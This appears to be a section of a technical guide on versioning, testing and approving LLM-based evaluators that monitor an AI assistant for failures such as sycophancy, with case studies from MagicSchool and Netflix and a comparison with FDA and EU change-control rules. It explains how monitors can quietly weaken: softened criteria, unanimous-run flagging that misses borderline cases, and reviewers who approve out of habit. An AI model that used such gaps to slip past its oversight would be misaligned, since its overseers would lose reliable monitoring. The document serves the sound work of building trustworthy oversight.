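To be able to look up a past verdict, an evaluator's owners must save the conversation, the full prompt, the evaluator's answer and the exact model version. To reproduce the verdict by running the evaluator again, they also need the model, which may no longer be available. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve language models as scorers of school essays. Because some vendors can change the model behind a name, the researchers gave every model the same 12 essays at three points during the study.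 Partway through, one version of Claude Sonnet could not score any of the 12 because its provider had restricted it as a legacy model. The researchers had its scores for the Portuguese essays but could not collect any for the English ones.

A model may give a different answer when rerun, even if it is still available. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes a framework that logs software versions, settings and a fingerprint of the data for every run, but warns that some hardware calculations and hosted closed models can still produce different results. Owners should therefore save every verdict when the evaluator gives it.

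### How four kinds of evaluator compare

| What the owners change | Reproduce an old verdict | See what changed and why | Identify who approved it | Tell whether a trend crosses a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written criteria | Needs the old wording and the old model | Easy if the editor records a reason | Usually the editor or a reviewer | Easy, because edits are few and have dates |
| Optimised prompt | Needs the old prompt and the old model | The wording is visible, but the reason may be only a higher test score | Nobody, unless the owners add an approval step | Possible, but there may be many changes |
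| Case memory | Also needs the memory as it was that day | Each record is readable, but their combined effect is not obvious | The author of each comment, but perhaps nobody for the whole | Hard, because every new record is a change |
| Fine-tuned weights | Easy if the owners keep the file and the software that runs it | Only the training data and test scores are readable | Someone who has seen only scores and sample verdicts | Easy, because each version has a release date |

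Fine-tuned weights are the hardest to explain, but they can be the easiest to run again. A case memory is easy to read but harder to rerun, because the owners can't reproduce a verdict from March unless they know which records the software retrieved for that conversation at the time.

Software can also make it easy to skip approval. The quick start in MLflow's documentation aligns an evaluator on 15 examples and then registers the new version without an approval step. The documentation includes a test that compares both the old and new versions against human labels, but owners have to run it themselves. The test also measures plain accuracy, which is a poor measure when the behaviour is rare.

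Readable criteria show what the owners asked for, but the evaluator may do something different. Zhang and Yang gave evaluators sound research proposals, each with a list of defects taken from a different proposal. Given the same instructions, the older version of Qwen lowered its scores by 0.95 points on average and the newer version by 0.30. In another test, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning increased the standard deviation of Mistral Small 3.2's scores from 0.31 to 0.53 but made no difference to the previous version.

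An outsider comparing two sets of criteria word by word would not have predicted either result, so the owners should publish or store a sample of verdicts with each version, including some that changed.

### From candidate to release

Suppose an editor in the running example writes a rule to catch emails that rely on a false claim. The new version starts as a candidate, which has a number and a written reason but does not yet affect the dashboard.

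The owners first test the candidate on labels that were not used to write it. In 300 fresh random conversations, it should catch about four more bad emails than the current version and make about six more mistaken flags. These differences are small, so the owners may want several weeks of labels. They should set the limits for an acceptable result before the test, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing figure afterwards.

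The candidate then has to catch every case in a fixed set of severe failures, such as 40 conversations in which the assistant plainly endorses a dangerous false claim. It also has to leave unflagged most of a second set of harmless conversations, such as debate speeches and letters that dispute a claim. Without the second set, a candidate could succeed by flagging everything.

Next, both versions score the same week of live conversations, but only the current version's scores go to the dashboard. The extra scoring costs about $16. Their scores differ on roughly 325 conversations, and a reviewer reads a random 30 of those.

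Someone who did not write the rule then decides whether to release it. Whether catching 135 more bad emails a week justifies 190 more mistaken flags depends on what the owners use the flags for, so the reviewer cannot decide from test scores alone.

If the reviewer approves, the owners add an entry to the version record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and start date | Version 5, from week 40 |
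| Change | One new rule in the criteria; same model, examples, threshold and baseline |
| Reason | Version 4 passed emails that rely on a false claim |
| Test results | Sensitivity up from 0.63 to 0.90; 190 more mistaken flags a week; all 40 severe cases caught |
| Effect on the same week | Version 4 flagged 8%, version 5 flagged 11% |
| Author and approver | Two names |
| Way back | Version 4, until the provider withdraws its model |

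The last line matters because a rollback (a return to the previous version) works only while that version can still run. Using the old criteria with a new model creates a third evaluator, whose verdicts may match neither of the other two. A rollback is also a change, so it needs its own entry.

### Joining two stretches of a trend

When version 5 goes live, the flagged rate jumps from 8% to 11%. Both versions scored the same conversations during the shared week, so the owners can tell that the evaluator caused the jump. If version 5 flags 12% a month later, they should compare that with version 5's earlier 11% and report a rise of one point, rather than the four points they would get by comparing it with version 4's 8%.

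Using the same conversations for both versions also makes the comparison more precise. If the new rule only adds flags, the measured difference has a typical chance error of about 0.6 points with a shared sample of 1,000 conversations. With a separate 1,000 for each version, the error would be about 1.3 points, because the two samples would also differ by chance.

It would be a mistake here for the owners to add three points to every earlier figure and draw one continuous line. Most of the additional flags come from a feature that did not exist at launch, so the new rule would have added far fewer flags then. An adjustment measured in one week is reliable only while the mix of conversations stays similar.

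If the owners saved the earlier conversations, they can avoid the problem by rescoring them all with version 5. Rescoring the 39 weeks before the release would cost about $620 and produce a single trend from one evaluator, which the owners could publish beside the original figures. If users have deleted their conversations or privacy rules prevent storage, the owners can only show a break in the line and the size of the jump in the shared week.

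Converting individual scores is harder than adjusting an average. When Zhang and Yang compared two versions of Gemma on a broad pool of proposals, the new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. Shifting every score by the same amount would have made one end worse. A straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual scores changed, for both Gemma and Qwen.

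They propose a test of about 200 calls to the evaluators to decide what to do with a new version:

- If it gives more than half of the anchors the same score, or barely separates good from bad, the owners should not deploy it.
- If it ranks the anchors in a different order, beyond what repeated scoring by one version would produce, they should score everything again or keep the old version.
- If only the general level of the scores has moved, they can convert old scores to the new scale.

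Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two further pairs of models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 qualified for conversion under the test. On the broader pool, conversion reduced disagreement about which proposals passed the cut-off from 33% to 19%. In a behaviour monitor, most ordinary conversations deserve the lowest score, so an evaluator that works well would fail the first rule unless the anchors included plenty of real cases.

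Re-scoring adjusts only for changes to the evaluator. If the raters' guidelines changed too, as they sometimes do at Netflix, the owners also need to have a shared sample relabelled blind.

### The deployments at Netflix and MagicSchool

Netflix has most of the parts of a controlled release, but Kong and colleagues have not had to use them in live service. During the five weeks of their large trial, the evaluator never triggered an alarm on the weekly samples of about 300 texts or on the newest titles, which the team checked separately. The reviewer therefore received no new criteria.

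This is decent evidence that a carefully tuned evaluator can last five weeks in a changing catalogue, but no evidence that the approval step would stop a bad update or that a rollback would be quick. Kong and colleagues also note that all their results come from experiments lasting months, while the shifts that worry them could take years.

MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, changed its evaluators. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of them, each looking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's distress or giving too much of an answer away. The evaluators send flagged replies to analysts but do not block them, and the analysts were getting more mistaken flags than they could read. When a second model checked 140,000 failures that the evaluators had reported over six months, it confirmed only 6% of them.

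Many evaluators now score a reply up to five times and flag it only if every run flags it. The team also chose the best model for each evaluator and softened many of the criteria so that only clear or pervasive failures count. It tested the changes on 2,482 invented cases that resemble difficult ordinary use and 570 invented severe failures.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
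| Flags that turned out to be real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were real) | 0.6% | 49% |
| Severe failures caught by the weakest evaluator | 73% | 100% |

The fall in mistaken flags is far too large to be due to chance, and analysts can now read the whole queue. The 49% figure is less certain, because the team checked the earlier flags with both fixed rules and human judgment but checked the later ones entirely by hand. The team also used the same 2,482 cases to choose the final versions, so the evaluators may do worse on new cases.

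Thirty of the 43 real failures were malformed or cut-off replies, which two evaluators caught with no false flags. The other 19 evaluators produced 58 flags, of which 13 (about 22%) were real. That rate is still a great improvement, and it is the more relevant one for monitoring behaviour such as sycophancy.

The results don't show how much each change contributed. For three of the most safety-critical evaluators, moving from one run to three reduced flags by about 40% on average. Based on the team's logs, the new criteria seem to account for most of the overall effect.

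### What a set of severe failures can miss

More lenient criteria can raise precision by changing what counts as a failure. One part of MagicSchool's old sycophancy criteria flagged a reply with three phrases of excessive praise close together. The new version requires at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching. A reply with four empty compliments and some useful feedback now passes. MagicSchool may have good reasons to ignore such replies, but a lower sycophancy rate after the edit would not show that the assistant had become less sycophantic.

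Testing an evaluator on the 570 severe failures cannot reveal this loss because they include no borderline cases. Reviewers removed any case that people found debatable. For most evaluators, several language models also had to agree that a case was a failure, which may have excluded the kinds of failure that models tend to overlook.

Requiring every run to agree has a similar effect. If each run flags a blatant failure 99% of the time, three independent runs will all flag it 97% of the time. If each run flags a borderline failure 60% of the time, three will all flag it only 22% of the time, and five only 8%. An evaluator could therefore keep its perfect record on severe cases and miss most of the milder ones. MagicSchool records cases on which the runs disagree, so analysts can still find some of the milder failures, but these cases do not enter the main queue.

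The record is also perfect partly because the team would not deploy a safety-critical evaluator unless it caught all its severe cases. Some evaluators had only 12 such cases, and an evaluator that catches all 12 could still have a true detection rate as low as about 74% on cases of the same kind.

These cases were still useful. In one, a student told the assistant that everything was falling apart and asked a question about schoolwork, and the assistant answered only the question. A candidate version of the student-safety evaluator passed this reply, so the team rejected that version. They might have released it if they had looked only at the number of flags.

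For the running example, the owners should add a fixed set of borderline cases, including soft endorsements, and record how people divided over each one. A candidate evaluator would not have to flag them all, but if it flagged far fewer than the current version, the reviewer would ask whether the editor meant to narrow the definition. People still need to label a random sample of cases to catch failures that nobody has thought of yet. At MagicSchool, nobody labelled the cases that the evaluators passed, so Rohlfs and colleagues cannot estimate how many ordinary failures the softer criteria miss.

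### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators have faced a related problem with products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a December 2024 edition. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely effects. The maker can then release the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

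Several details would suit an evaluator. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the previous edition, covers both automatic and manual updates. It requires the maker to set acceptance criteria in advance, and recommends testing on data not used for training or tuning. According to Healthcare Dive, makers should tell users on the device's label that it has such a plan, which makes a silent change less likely. In slides on the current guidance, the FDA asks makers to assess the changes together as well as one by one.

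The 2024 transcript also contains a safeguard against slow drift. Makers can get some new devices cleared by showing that they are equivalent to older ones. If the older device has a change plan, makers must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. Comparing each new evaluator with the launch version follows the same principle.

The EU's AI Act has similar rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI tools for hiring. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose (text as of July 30, 2026, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider specified and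 documented them in advance. Article 15 requires developers of such systems to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Neither set of rules was written for evaluators like this. A sycophancy monitor is not a medical device, and on its own it would not normally be a high-risk system. If the assistant were high-risk, the monitor would more likely be part of the provider's post-market monitoring, which the Act defines as collecting and reviewing experience with a system in use. The rule on feedback loops is the closest match, because an evaluator that influences its raters and then learns from their labels is part of such a loop. But the rule does not obviously cover raters who have simply got used to the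 assistant.

Another difference is that a device that looks for tumours can often be checked against a later biopsy, while a sycophancy evaluator can be checked only against people's judgments. A change plan that allowed any update improving agreement with the current raters would therefore permit absorption. The owners could prevent this by letting software update the examples and wording only while the average score of the launch anchors stays within 0.2 points of its launch value. If each weekly update lowered that average by 0.02, the software would have to stop after ten weeks and wait for a person.

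In a discussion paper (2026), the FDA is seeking comments until October 19, 2026 on devices that use generative AI, including products built on other companies' models. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks about monitoring the underlying model as well as the device maker's own. The paper sets no policy, but owners whose evaluator runs on a hosted model also have the problem of monitoring another company's model.

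### Urgent repairs and routine approvals

An approval step can delay a repair when the monitor is already giving bad figures. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy evaluator, and the share of replies that passed fell from 97% to 11% in one day. It took staff time to establish that the replies had not become worse. If a new version of the evaluator then needed two weeks of tests, analysts would receive worthless flags throughout that period.

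But most emergencies do not require a new evaluator. The person on duty can mark the affected figures as unreliable and return to the previous version, which needs no approval because it has already passed the tests. If the old model is no longer available, people can label a random sample to estimate the weekly rate for a while, though with a larger margin of error.

The harder emergency is a dangerous new kind of reply that the evaluator has never detected, where a delay could hurt users. The owners can release a separate evaluator for that failure the same day, after a quick check on severe and harmless cases. They can report its flags separately so that the main trend stays intact while the slower tests run. This approach also fits MagicSchool's experience with five broad evaluators that had to check whole sets of instructions. They never became precise enough to deploy, and the team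 concluded that it should build a specific evaluator for each of the most important instructions.

A reviewer who receives a candidate every week, always with better test scores than the last, will also probably start approving out of habit, without reading the conversations. The annotators who adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions show how easily a plausible proposal can sway people. MagicSchool's reviewers rejected versions with good numbers when the criteria no longer described a failure that the team could defend, but they were working on a single large project. Nobody has reported how well such reviewers do after a year of weekly approvals, and Netflix's reviewer has had no changes to approve.

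A reviewer is less likely to approve updates out of habit if the owners release them monthly and use software to reject candidates that fail the tests. The reviewer then has time to judge whether the evaluator still measures the behaviour the owners care about, which software cannot do. The reviewer should not report to the team that builds the assistant, because more lenient criteria make that team's work look better.

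The owners can also test the approval step. Once or twice a year, a colleague could submit a candidate that catches every severe case but ignores soft endorsements. A reviewer who reads the conversations on which the two versions disagree should notice the flaw. If the reviewer approves the candidate, the owners should stop the release and recheck the last few versions that reviewer approved.
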